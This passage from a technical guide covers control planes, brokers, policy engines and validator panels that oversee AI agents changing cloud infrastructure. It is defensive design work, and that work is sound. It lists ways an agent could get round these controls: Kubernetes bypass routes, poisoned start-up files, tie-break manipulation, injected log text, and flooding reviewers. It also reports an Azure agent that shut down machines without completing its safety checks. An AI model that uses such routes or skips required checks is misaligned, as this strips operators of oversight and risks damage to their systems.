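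Both checks depend on the change passing through the API server. In *Kubernetes API Server Bypass Risks*, the Kubernetes project lists several routes that don't:

- The kubelet, a program on each node, starts containers described by files in a certain directory. If such a container fails the admission check, it runs anyway.
- The kubelet also has its own network interface, which can run commands in any container on the node. Kubernetes neither checks these commands at admission nor records them in its audit log.
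- The cluster keeps its state in a database called etcd. Any certificate that etcd trusts for client access can be used to read and change everything in it, typically including certificates issued only for health checks.
- Anyone who can reach a node's container runtime socket, a local connection for managing containers, can start new ones.

An owner who removes all four write rights from an agent but grants it the "get" right on every resource has still given it a way to change the system. The agent needs "get" to observe the cluster, but "get" on the nodes/proxy resource also lets it run commands in containers through the kubelet interface. It is safer to list the resources the agent may read.

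Other rights let an account acquire more rights. *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a Kubernetes guide, warns about the rights to impersonate other users, issue tokens for existing accounts and control admission webhooks. An agent that can issue a token for the broker's account can act as the broker. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* adds the "escalate" and "bind" rights and the right to create certificate requests.

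### Files that trusted software obeys

The kubelet's directory is an example of an indirect route, in which the agent writes a file and a more powerful program acts on it later. NVIDIA lists shell start-up files, Git settings and the configuration files of the agent's own tools as further examples. An agent that cannot run commands may still be able to write one into a start-up file, and the command runs when somebody next opens a terminal.

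In operations work, an agent that can edit a repository has a similar route to production if a deployment pipeline applies whatever configuration it finds there. The agent then has the pipeline's authority over production, even with no cloud credentials of its own. The owner can stop the agent from writing to the repository, or make the pipeline submit each change to the control plane instead of applying it directly.

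NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, recommends that the operating system block writes outside the agent's workspace. It also recommends blocking all writes to agent configuration files, wherever the files are, with no option for a user to approve an exception. Checks inside the agent's software are weaker because they can inspect a command but not what happens once it starts another program. A list of permitted commands has the same weakness, because coding agents routinely install packages and a malicious package can run its own code during installation.

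Shared memory can work the same way. If a team shares one agent, a user with few rights could teach the agent something that it later acts on in an administrator's session. The Azure design uses the caller's role to decide which memory a session can read or write.

### Restricting the network

An agent that proposes firewall changes needs to reach the control plane, its monitoring sources and perhaps a hosted language model. A default-deny policy blocks all other destinations. When NVIDIA's testers encountered such controls, they had to work through the agent instead of connecting directly to its machine, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They still persuaded agents to reveal secrets in the chat.

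*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, argues for checks at both the tool and the network, built so that a bug in one does not disable the other. A network check can usually identify where a request is going but not what it will do. For example, reading AWS firewall rules and changing them use the same service address, so a network rule that permits reads also permits changes, and the target still has to refuse the changes.

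Owners should also check which network mode is in force. Azure SRE Agent's default mode lets it reach any internet address, according to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, although Mehta and Agarwal describe its egress as denied by default. Even in the strictest mode, connector traffic travels over the public internet during the preview.

### Trying each route

He and Yu tested their prototype with nine kinds of fault or attack, including missing certificates, reused nonces and altered parameters. They ran 1,000 cases of each, and no improper change got through. But these cases all tested the checks at the broker or its proxy. In none of them did the agent call AWS or Kubernetes directly under its own identity, so the experiment is evidence that the broker's checks work, but it doesn't test the assumption that the agent can't bypass the broker.

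An owner can test that assumption from inside the agent's sandbox. The tester tries to add a rule to a disposable firewall group that has the same protections as the real one, first with the agent's identity and then with each credential on the list. Each attempt should fail with a permission error. A timeout or a malformed-request error doesn't show whether access is blocked, so the tester should also send the same change through the broker and confirm that it succeeds. Indirect routes need their own tests, such as writing a harmless command into a start-up file and checking whether it runs.

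The denials can also block legitimate work. AWS advises moving accounts under a new policy one at a time or in small groups, in case the policy locks people out of services they need.

These tests need repeating whenever a tool or an access rule changes. Microsoft reports that its controls blocked an action through one tool but allowed it through another. It also found that a tool server could expand what it offered without notice after the team had approved it.

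### What the agent can still do

An agent with no route around the broker can still request harmful actions that the policy permits. Azure SRE Agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. It had the authority to do this and used a valid path. A broker would have stopped it only if the policy had required evidence from all five checks. (A series of individually harmless requests can cause damage too, which makes the policy harder to write.)

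An agent can also leak data it is allowed to read. Silverlock describes a finance agent that reads account ledgers and can open support cases with an outside payment company. A ledger contains hidden instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. In Silverlock's design, the system removes the agent's access to the outside company before releasing any protected data. The agent can then send only a fixed set of totals and status values, with no free text, to one internal channel. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still escape through a compromised recipient or an output format that allows too much. In a control plane, an agent could also leak data through its proposals. For example, it could hide a secret in a rule's description, which then reaches every validator, including any hosted by an outside company.

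Finally, the agent can wear out its reviewers. An attacker who controls it could send dozens of harmless requests and then a dangerous one, hoping the reviewer has stopped reading. Silverlock compares this with a Windows feature that asked users for confirmation so often that they clicked through without looking. Limiting each agent's request rate helps. Silverlock also proposes that people approve the bounds of a task in advance. Routine actions within those bounds then need no approval, and the system rejects anything outside them. This leaves reviewers with fewer requests, but a mistake in the bounds affects every run of the task.

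## Writing and protecting the policy

Once the agent can act only through the broker, the owner's policy determines how much harm the agent can do. Even a correct rule offers no protection if the component that applies it misinterprets the request, or if someone can replace the rule with an older version.

### From request to execution contract

An agent may phrase a request as ordinary text or as a tool call. In He and Yu's design, the compiler turns either into a contract that states the operation, target and parameters, along with the conditions that must hold before and after the change. For the firewall request, these might be that sg-01 has no rule for port 443 before the change and exactly one afterwards. Rules are easier to write for contracts than for free text because the port, for example, is always a number in the same field.

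Like repeated JSON fields, a leading zero in an IP address can make two components read the same contract differently. Suppose the owner's rule allows only source addresses that begin with 10, and the agent submits the range 010.0.0.0/16. Some programs ignore the leading zero and read 010 as 10, while others treat it as octal (base eight) and read it as 8. If the policy engine reads 10 and the firewall reads 8, the engine applies the owner's rule correctly and approves the range, but the firewall opens port 443 to 65,536 addresses on the public internet.

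AWS engineers found disagreements like this while building Cedar, a language for access rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how they ran two implementations on the same random inputs. Only one accepted octal numbers in IP addresses, and the two computed different lengths for the same text because there are several ways to count characters. The team dropped the length feature. It also found a bug in an outside package for parsing IP addresses, and eventually wrote its own parser.

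A canonical form that standardizes only field order and spacing would leave 010.0.0.0/16 unchanged. Storing the address in the contract as numbers and rejecting leading zeros is safer. Because the compiler is untrusted, the policy engine and the broker should each reject any contract that departs from the exact format instead of trying to interpret it.

### Scoring the consequences

To score a contract C, He and Yu's consequence scorer adds five estimates, each multiplied by a weight:

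R(C) = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

They do not publish the weights, the scale of each estimate or the scores at which the level changes. Their firewall example has a score of 8.5 with no breakdown. The table below reaches the same total using invented weights and invented estimates, with each estimate on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Term | What it estimates | Invented weight | Invented estimate | Product |
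|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, blast radius | Resources, services and network zones affected | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| P, privilege expansion | Extra credentials or access the change needs | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| D, data sensitivity | Risk of exposing personal or regulated data | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| I, irreversibility | Cost and difficulty of undoing the change | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| U, uncertainty | Missing telemetry or weak evidence | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
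| Total | | | | 8.5 |

The score, the owner's policy and any legal restrictions on where data may go then determine one of six autonomy levels:

| Level | Name | He and Yu's example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Advisory | Diagnostic query | The agent can only read |
| L1 | Manual draft | Batch restarts | The agent drafts a contract and a person submits it |
| L2 | Bounded autonomous | Restarting a stateless service | The policy engine's rules |
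| L3 | Governed autonomous | Autoscaling or a rollback | Validators' approval, tied to the evidence |
| L4 | High-stakes autonomous | Firewall change or log export | Validators' approval, several human signatures and revocation checks |
| L5 | Prohibited | Deleting audit logs | No agent may do it |

Suppose L3 starts at a score of 3 and L4 at 7 (these thresholds are invented too). The firewall request scores 8.5, so it goes to human operators. Now suppose sg-01 also protects a login service that a dozen other services use, but the evidence lists only one web server. The scorer estimates the blast radius at 4 instead of 9, so that term contributes 2.0 and the total falls to 6.0, which puts the request at L3, where no human sees it.

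Even when every estimate is right, adding the terms together can produce a low total for an action that scores high on one of them. Suppose an agent tries to delete the only backup of a minor database. Irreversibility is 10, which contributes 2.0. If blast radius and data sensitivity are both 1 and the other terms are 0, the total is 2.7, so the policy engine's rules alone can approve a permanent deletion. Muruaga's authorisation layer has the same weakness because it adds weighted estimates of irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, and asks for human approval only when the total exceeds a single threshold.

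Minimum checks that a low score cannot override solve both problems. An owner could require human approval for every firewall change and for any action with an irreversibility score of 8 or more. The second rule still depends on the scorer's estimate, so the first is more reliable.

### What the certificate records

The admission service signs a certificate only if four conditions all hold:

Admit(C) = Φ_policy(C) ∧ Φ_evidence(C, E) ∧ Φ_assurance(C) ∧ Φ_authority(C)

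The symbol ∧ means "and", and E is the evidence.

- Φ_policy: the policy permits this kind of action on this target.
- Φ_evidence: the required evidence exists, is recent and comes from an approved source.
- Φ_assurance: the contract has passed every check on its path.
- Φ_authority: the broker's identity, the validity period and the revocation state are all in order.

Unlike the score, this formula does not let a strong result in one part make up for a weak one elsewhere. A request whose evidence is a day too old fails even if the validators are unanimous.

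He and Yu's certificate has twelve fields:

- the contract and a hash of the evidence;
- the score, the level and the path;
- the validators' signed votes and the human approvers' signatures;
- the identity the broker will use and the period in which it may act;
- the policy version and the revocation epoch;
- the admission service's own signature.

The broker uses the last three groups to decide whether the permission is genuine and still in force. The score and the path matter mostly afterwards, when an investigator wants to know why nobody reviewed a damaging change. Nothing in the list makes the certificate single-use, because it has no nonce, though He and Yu's later broker design adds one.

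### What the prototype measured

Of the 500 contracts in He and Yu's test, 200 were for cloud infrastructure, 150 for software deployment and 150 for data governance. Three experts labelled each contract with the right decision, the right path and whether it was safe, and settled disagreements by majority vote and discussion. All five runs used one workstation, with simulated cloud services and recorded or synthetic evidence.

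| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts' choice of path | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with reviewing everything | 68.2% |
| Median time to admit a contract that needs only rules | 1.84 ms |
| Median time to admit a contract that needs validators | 185 ms |
| Average size of a certificate record | 3.4 KB |

The timings suggest that the checks themselves are fast, although a real deployment would add network delays and the time people take to review a request.

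The unsafe admission rate is much harder to interpret. The five runs used the same 500 contracts, so they are not 2,500 independent tests. If the same two contracts got through every time, the result is two failures in 500. Even if the 500 contracts were a random sample of real requests, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.05% and 1.4%. He and Yu also do not report how many of the contracts were unsafe. If 250 were, the system stopped more than 99% of them, but if only 20 were, it stopped 90%.

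"Unsafe" here means that the experts judged an admission to conflict with the safety policy or with what people intended. No real system broke, so the experiment could not reveal harm that the experts failed to foresee. It also does not show how much the design improves on simpler ones. He and Yu describe seven baselines, including ordinary access rules and human approval of everything, but do not report an unsafe admission rate for any of them.

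### A series of permitted steps

A policy that checks each contract separately cannot catch a harmful series of approved steps. In He and Yu's example, an agent opens a firewall, widens an access role, rolls back a service and exports logs.

Muruaga's layer records which kinds of action a session has already taken so that it can block forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside. An agent can evade that rule by reading the document, writing its contents somewhere else and sending the copy through an internal channel. A rule that forbids those three actions in that order catches the attempt.

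Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what any mechanism of this kind can enforce. His monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. It knows the past, but not what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Write P(σ) for "the execution σ is acceptable", where an execution is a sequence of steps. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three requirements:

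- It judges each execution on its own, so a program complies if P(σ) holds for every execution σ that it can produce.
- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If P(τ) is false for some finite sequence τ, it is false for every continuation of τ. The program might halt at any point, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a remedy.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

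Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. This technical term means only that some specified bad event never happens, which is much narrower than the safety guarantee of a control plane.

Schneider's standard example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may send messages. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read" and stops the program if it then tries to send. In the same way, a control plane could forbid log exports after an agent has opened a firewall to the internet. The same policies are enforceable whether the monitor refuses the request or stops the agent.

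A monitor cannot enforce some policies. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret were different, and the monitor observes only one execution. The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that every request eventually gets an answer, because an unanswered request may still get one later. Even a deadline in seconds is unenforceable, although it is a safety property, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

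A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead. Forbidding every outside message after a confidential read prevents that kind of leak but also blocks harmless messages. Muruaga measured how the whole authorisation layer affected task completion on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks and injected attacks. Across 949 task-attack combinations, the share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

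History rules are also easy to get wrong. Schneider warns that a ban on sending works only if the policy's author has identified every way to send, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, the success rate of data-theft attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%. The layer must also decide requests one at a time, or both halves of a forbidden pair could pass before either enters the history.

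Muruaga's history resets each session, so an attacker can avoid being blocked by splitting a plan between two sessions. A control plane could instead keep a history for each target. That would catch some split plans, but it would also block an agent because of what an unrelated agent did last week. The owner would therefore have to decide how long an action stays in the history.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also treats security as a property of the whole path, and its rules track budgets, memory and approvals as well. In their own evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of events that broke the policy, leaving about one in twenty without an intervention.

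### What the proofs about Cedar cover

Cedar is the best-documented attempt to apply mathematical proof to a policy engine. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a user or program on a resource, under stated conditions. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can apply Cedar rules to agents' tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code.

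Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language whose software can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the model:

1. If any "forbid" rule matches a request, the answer is no.
2. If no "permit" rule matches, the answer is no.
3. If the answer is yes, some "permit" rule matched.
4. The order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference.
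5. Evaluating only the rules relevant to a request gives the same answer as evaluating all of them.
6. A rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user.
7. Every computation finishes.

The second property makes mistakes less dangerous. *Brain API* (2026) describes translating Cedar's example policies for a different engine and comparing its decisions with Cedar's on 81 requests. The translation matched all 71 of Cedar's refusals but only 7 of its 10 approvals. Because the translation refused whatever it did not recognise, all three errors blocked legitimate requests instead of allowing forbidden ones.

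The proofs apply to the Lean model, which has about 1,700 lines, and not to the nearly 15,700 lines of Rust code that customers run. To check that the two agree, Disselkoen and colleagues run millions of random policies and requests through both every day and investigate any disagreement. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. Testing missed at least nine others, all since fixed. One of those nine was in the Rust code that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which many access rules depend on. The parser, which turns the text of a policy into a form the engine can evaluate, has no model.

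*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) argues that this approach moves trust elsewhere without removing it. The paper's system generates the enforcement code from the specification and proves that the two correspond, but it requires a less expressive language. That might be a good tradeoff for a control plane with a few dozen operations.

Cedar's proofs also don't cover whether the facts in a request are true. If the control plane wrongly labels 8.0.0.0/16 as a private range, Cedar will apply the rules for private ranges. A Cedar request describes one action, so the control plane has to supply any history as an extra fact. The component that keeps this history belongs to the TCB for every rule that uses it. He and Yu's prototype used a different engine, Open Policy Agent, so none of these proofs apply to it.

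### Catching a bad policy before release

The most common policy failure is a rule that permits too much. He and Yu acknowledge that their design cannot correct such a rule, because an authorised update can be too permissive.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when it runs. If someone misspells the port field in a rule forbidding port 22, Cedar skips the rule, and a broader "permit" rule may let the request through. The validator catches this kind of mistake, but only if the owner describes the expected fields in a schema and runs the validator before every release.

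A second person should approve each policy change, and the policy engine should load only releases that carry the required signatures. This stops one careless or dishonest administrator from changing the rules alone. It also stops an agent that can edit the policy's repository, as long as the agent cannot reach the signing keys. Rules drafted by a language model should go through the same review. AWS's gateway, for example, can convert ordinary English into Cedar, but the resulting rule may not be what the author intended.

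Changing one word of the policy can affect thousands of requests, so reviewers need to see an edit's effects as well as its text. The owner can replay past requests from the ledger under the old and new rules and show reviewers every decision that changes. Refusals that become approvals deserve the most attention. To replay requests, the owner must keep the evidence itself, because rules can't evaluate a hash, which only confirms that the evidence is unaltered. He and Yu's replay service does something similar after a release, checking recent certificates against the updated policy. They report 100% "replay completeness", but this measures only whether each ledger entry had the schema context it needed.

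For the policies it supports, Cedar's symbolic compiler can find dangerous requests that replay misses because nobody has made them yet. It translates two versions of a policy into logical formulas, and a solver searches for any request that the new version permits and the old one denies. If such a request exists, the tool returns it as a concrete example (*AutoCedar*, 2026). A reviewer might then see that a new firewall rule allows port 443 from anywhere, even though no agent has ever asked for that. AWS released the compiler as open source in 2025.

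The translation into logic can be wrong too. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle encoding mistakes can silently undermine an analysis and are hard to catch by testing, and presents a framework for proving such analyses correct. Even a correct comparison only finds differences from the old policy, so it will not flag access to port 22 from the internet if the old policy already allowed it. The owner should therefore also check each release against a short list of things that must never be possible.

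### Old versions and limits at the target

Signatures alone do not prevent an attacker from downgrading the system to an older, weaker policy, because the old release also has a genuine signature. In He and Yu's design, the certificate includes the policy version, and the broker refuses any certificate whose version differs from the active one. Fatmi tested a similar check with 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy, and all failed.

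These checks don't establish that the active version is the right one. If an attacker makes last year's policy active, the admission service and the broker will both use it, and their versions will match. Each trusted component should store the highest release number it has accepted and reject any release with a lower number. An owner who wants the old rules back can sign them again under a new number.

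Finally, the target can enforce limits that hold even if the policy is wrong. If no agent may ever delete audit logs, the cloud platform can also block the broker's identity from deleting them. Schneider's analysis supports this arrangement because when several monitors run together, an action must satisfy all of their policies, so adding a monitor cannot weaken the others. The limits need different administrators and a different release process from the policy, or one mistake could remove both protections.

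Such limits work best for blanket prohibitions. AWS's access rules may be unable to check the details of the port 443 request, so for that request the owner still depends on the policy and on the people and models that review the change.

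## Using validators, evidence and human approvers that may be wrong

Policy rules alone are not enough to decide whether opening port 443 is a sensible response to the outage, so the control plane also relies on its oracles: validator models, telemetry sources and human operators. If an oracle is wrong or compromised, how well the trusted components can protect themselves depends mainly on whether they can check its answer.

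### Answers that a program can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Proof-carrying code uses this to let a host computer safely run a program from an untrusted supplier. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the host's safety rule, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area. The host works out from the program what the proof must establish, and a small checker verifies each step. Finding the proof may take a large, complex tool, but that tool can stay outside the TCB because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

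Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers. A checker compares each compiled program with its source and refuses the output unless it can confirm that the two behave the same way. A compiler bug then causes a refusal instead of a wrong program, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is always correct. The checker may also refuse some correct output because it can't verify the compiler's changes.

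A control plane can use this approach for some questions about networks. Suppose the policy forbids any route from the internet to a payroll database, and an untrusted tool claims that a new firewall rule creates no such route. The trusted checker asks the tool for a list of everything that traffic from the internet could reach, directly or through other machines. It then goes through the table of permitted connections, including the new one, and confirms that:

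- the internet is on the list;
- the payroll database is not;
- no permitted connection leads from something on the list to something off it.

If all three hold, traffic from the internet can reach only machines on the list, so it can't reach the database. If the tool omits a machine on a route to the database, some listed machine will connect to an unlisted one and the check will fail. The checker is short enough to read in full, but it needs an accurate table of connections.

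A program can also check the wrong thing. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example contract for pruning old backup files. One condition, "active-restores-exist", requires at least one storage volume to be labelled as a backup. An agent could delete every file on the volume and still meet this condition, because the empty volume would remain. A better check would restore a backup onto a spare machine and query the result.

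Deciding whether to open port 443 during an outage takes judgement, and no small program can check that decision. A validator's signature on an approval shows which validator approved which contract, but not whether the approval was right.

### How Semantic Quorum Assurance works

Semantic Quorum Assurance (SQA) collects judgements from a panel of language models. In He and Yu's motivating example, an agent has to free disk space on a database's backup volume. It finds a directory called "active", takes the name to mean backups still being written, and deletes the contents, which are the only backups that could restore the database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access rules would allow it.

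SQA reviews a change in five steps:

1. The agent submits an execution contract and an evidence chain, which records what it observed, which tools it ran and why it wants the change.
2. The control plane scores the risk and selects two, four or seven validators. Each has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, which its prompt describes.
3. Each validator runs in its own sandbox without a network connection. The control plane gives it a read-only file with the parts of the system's state that its role may see. The validator reaches its language model through a proxy, which tries to remove keys and internal addresses before anything goes to an outside company.
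4. The validator approves or rejects the contract and signs a record of its vote. The record also contains a confidence score, the validator's reasons, its identity and role, and hashes of the contract and the evidence.
5. An aggregator combines the votes. A gate, which does the work of both the admission service and the broker, checks them again before it makes the change.

The gate requires six conditions:

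- The panel is exactly the one that a fixed selection algorithm picks for this contract.
- No two validators on the panel have an estimated failure correlation above a limit.
- The approvals carry enough weight. Each validator i has an authority weight wᵢ and a confidence score cᵢ, and the sum of wᵢcᵢ over the approving validators must reach a threshold.
- No validator in a critical role has rejected the contract with high confidence. Such a rejection is a veto.
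- Every signature is valid.
- Every vote covers the same contract, the same evidence and the current value of a counter that advances with each change to that part of the infrastructure.

Riskier contracts need more approval weight and lower correlation among approvers. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 (the numbers here are invented), and a security auditor and a database administrator both approve, each with weight 1.0. The auditor's confidence is 0.9 and the administrator's is 0.8. Multiplying each weight by its confidence and adding the results gives 1.7, so the contract passes. A cost reviewer's rejection wouldn't reduce that total, so it would have no effect unless cost reviewers have a veto.

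The correlation limit addresses the possibility that several validators make the same mistake. Let Fᵢ be 1 when validator i judges a contract wrongly and 0 when it judges correctly. The correlation between validators i and j is

ρᵢⱼ = Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / √(Var(Fᵢ) Var(Fⱼ))

The correlation between two validators' errors is 0 if their mistakes have no linear relationship and 1 if they always fail on the same contracts. The control plane estimates it separately for each type of work, using contracts whose correct answers are known.

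Most of this works without trusting the validators, but it requires trusting the data about them. If an attacker edits the registry to list one model under three names, a panel of three copies of that model will meet the diversity rule. The registry, weights, correlation estimates and thresholds therefore belong in the TCB for any guarantee of a diverse panel.

Two details of the design need to change. According to He and Yu, the control plane calculates each confidence score from the validator's past accuracy. But the validator signs the score as part of its own vote, and their threat model includes a compromised validator that inflates it. The aggregator should use its own figure and ignore the validator's. The selection algorithm also breaks ties with a value computed from the contract, so an agent that knows the registry could reword a contract until the tie-break selects validators it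 can fool. To prevent this, the control plane could break ties with a random value drawn after the agent submits the contract, and record the value so that the gate can repeat the selection.

### What the experiment measured

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates covering Kubernetes, databases, and access and network security. Rules assigned the labels and two authors checked them, giving 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous scenarios. The researchers used 100 scenarios to set the weights and correlations and kept 400 for testing. The main results exclude the 30 ambiguous test scenarios. The researchers ran each of the other 370 through the system five times.

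| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, checking its own contract | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel that uses one compact model throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full SQA | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| SQA without diversity | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| SQA without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| SQA without confidence weights | 2.1% | 5.8% |
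| SQA with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The drop from 18.5% to 0.3% is large, but the 18.5% comes from an agent reviewing its own proposal, which is a weak baseline. The experiment didn't test a single strong validator, separate from the proposer and with a good prompt, which might have done much better. The one-model panel used only the compact model, while the full system also used two frontier models, so some of the gap between them may come from stronger models rather than more varied ones.

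The test included 120 unsafe scenarios across 600 trials, so 0.3% is about two approvals. Both could have come from the same scenario. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.8%, but it applies only to scenarios like those in the test.

Real changes may be harder to validate than the test scenarios, because the validators' roles closely match the planted hazards. The unsafe scenarios include deleting the only backup, exposing administrative ports and granting excessive privileges, and the validators include a backup reviewer, a security auditor and an access reviewer. This match may be why generic roles did so badly. A hazard that falls outside every validator's role could get through more often.

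He and Yu report no results for the ambiguous scenarios, which lacked enough telemetry for a definite answer. A careful validator should have rejected these or asked for help. This omission matters too, because telemetry is often missing during an outage.

The median review took 1.45 seconds with two validators, 2.36 with four and 4.12 with seven. The average cost ranged from about half a cent to eight cents. A few seconds is acceptable for a firewall change but not for a decision the system makes on every network packet.

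### When validators make the same mistake

Suppose three validators each miss 10% of unsafe actions, and two approvals are enough. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them miss an unsafe action is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as a gap in their shared training data, makes all three fail together 2% of the time. Each validator still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 8.2% of the remaining cases. The group then misses 2% from the common cause and about 1.9% from separate mistakes, or 3.9% in total. If all three always make the same mistakes, the group misses 10%, the same as a single validator.

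Requiring all three to approve helps much less when mistakes have a common cause:

| How mistakes occur | Missed if two approvals suffice | Missed if all three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| All three fail together 2% of the time | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Adding more validators that share the common cause cannot bring the rate below 2%. Requiring unanimity also blocks more legitimate work. If each validator independently rejects 5% of safe actions, the two-approval rule blocks 0.7% of them and the unanimous rule blocks 14.3%.

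He and Yu tested the effect of correlation by resampling the validators' recorded results. SQA's unsafe approval rate rose from 0.1% at zero correlation to 0.8% at 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. The design can therefore tolerate moderate correlation, provided the control plane's estimates are about right.

Those estimates rest on little data because only 30 of the 100 calibration scenarios were unsafe, or about ten for each type of work if they were spread evenly. A validator that misses 10% of unsafe actions would miss about one of the ten. If a second validator misses the same one, the estimated correlation on these cases is 1. If it misses a different one, the estimate is slightly below 0. If either validator misses none, the formula divides by zero. Mistakes on safe contracts add some information, but they don't show which dangerous changes would fool both validators.

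As He and Yu acknowledge, pairwise estimates can also fail to capture failures shared by three or more validators. Three validators that each miss 10% can have zero correlation in every pair and still all fail together 1% of the time, which is ten times the rate for independent mistakes.

The prototype also couldn't make its largest panels fully diverse. It had four classes of model and six roles, so a panel of seven had to repeat at least one class and at least one role. These panels reviewed the riskiest contracts, which have the strictest correlation limit.

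An owner who wants better estimates can give the panel many known-bad contracts and record how often the whole panel fails. Replacing one model with an ordinary program that checks a specific condition also helps, because the program is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the models. But even this may not make the failures independent. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by He and Yu, separately developed versions of a program still had correlated failures.

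An attacker can also keep trying. If the group misses 2.8% of unsafe requests and its mistakes on different requests are unrelated, an agent that submits 50 different unsafe requests has a 76% chance of getting at least one approved. The admission service should therefore count rejections and suspend an agent after a few serious ones.

### Signed but false telemetry

An attacker who controls a telemetry source can send false reports with genuine signatures. He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary design checks signatures and freshness, but they list false reports from authorised sources as a remaining risk.

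One false report can mislead the whole panel. In the backup example, if an attacker makes the monitoring system falsely report a second, recent backup, validators built on four different models could all reason correctly from that report and approve the deletion. Correlation estimates made with accurate telemetry would not reveal this risk. SQA's risk score doesn't help much either, because it rises when evidence is old or missing, and the attacker supplies plenty of fresh evidence.

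A compromised agent may not need to falsify anything, because the evidence chain covers only what the agent chose to look at. It can avoid the log that would have counted against its request. The control plane should therefore fetch a fixed set of evidence for each type of action, as SQA partly does with the state file it prepares for each validator. The agent should also have no write access to the logs and metrics that the control plane uses as evidence.

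For risky actions, the policy can require two largely independent sources of evidence. Before a firewall change, for example, the control plane could read the current rules from the cloud service and have a test machine try to connect. Two dashboards that draw on the same sensor count as one source. If the sources disagree, the admission service should refuse the change or send it to a person. Even if they agree, all the minimum checks should still apply.

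The owner can also limit the harm from a false report that gets through. A cleanup operation could move old backups to a quarantine area for a week before deleting them. If the second backup turns out not to exist, the owner can still recover the first.

### Injected text that reaches the validators

Validators read contract parameters, log entries and the agent's reasons, any of which may contain text from an attacker. For instance, an attacker can send a web request whose user name contains an instruction to approve the next change, and that instruction can end up in a log entry the validator reads.

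SQA has three defences against prompt injection. It parses contracts into typed fields, puts markers around untrusted data in the prompt, and uses different models so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the others. Typed fields work well for a port number, but they can't make a log message or an explanation safe to read. The markers are tokens like any others, so they have the weakness that Bhattarai and Vu describe. Using different models may help, but He and Yu's unsafe scenarios are operational mistakes without injected instructions, so their results don't show how much it helps against injection. He and Yu accept that prompt injection remains a risk.

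The sandbox limits the damage a hijacked validator can do. The validator can't make the change itself, but it can cast a false vote, and it might leak data through the model proxy if the proxy's filters miss it.

A stronger defence is to give validators less text to read. An ordinary program can turn logs into typed facts, such as "412 refused connections to port 443 in ten minutes", and the control plane can withhold the agent's explanation. This loses information, because an unusual fault may appear only in the wording of an error message. As a compromise, some validators could read the full text while at least one validator with a veto sees only the typed facts. An instruction hidden in a log message can't reach that validator, although false numbers still can.

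Injected text can also make a validator reject a change. An attacker who can trigger a veto could block repairs to a service they are attacking. Operators need a way to replace a validator quickly, and break-glass access if the panel can't answer in time.

### Tired human approvers

People may know things that a model doesn't, for example that the finance team is closing its accounts tonight. But people also get tired, and He and Yu argue that reviewing dozens of harmless requests an hour leads to careless approvals. They didn't test this. Their comparison with human review assumes a median wait of 12 minutes and leaves human accuracy blank.

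The Sovereign Assurance Boundary spares operators from reading the agent's full reasoning, separates roles, and checks approvals for trends. Even with these measures, He and Yu expect some people to approve bad changes under pressure.

An owner can't easily measure how well operators catch bad requests when bad requests are rare. If one request in 500 is bad and an operator reviews 50 a day, the operator sees a bad one about every ten working days. The owner can add test requests that are known to be bad and count how many the operator catches. The admission service must recognise these tests and never sign certificates for them, whatever the operator decides. The tests should resemble real mistakes, or operators will learn to spot the tests.

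Requiring a second approver helps only if that person reviews the request. Someone who sees that a senior colleague has already approved a change may agree without checking it. The console can hide each decision until both have been submitted. It can also ask each approver to enter the expected port and address range before it shows the contract, so that they have to think about the change before signing.

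### When the approval screen is false

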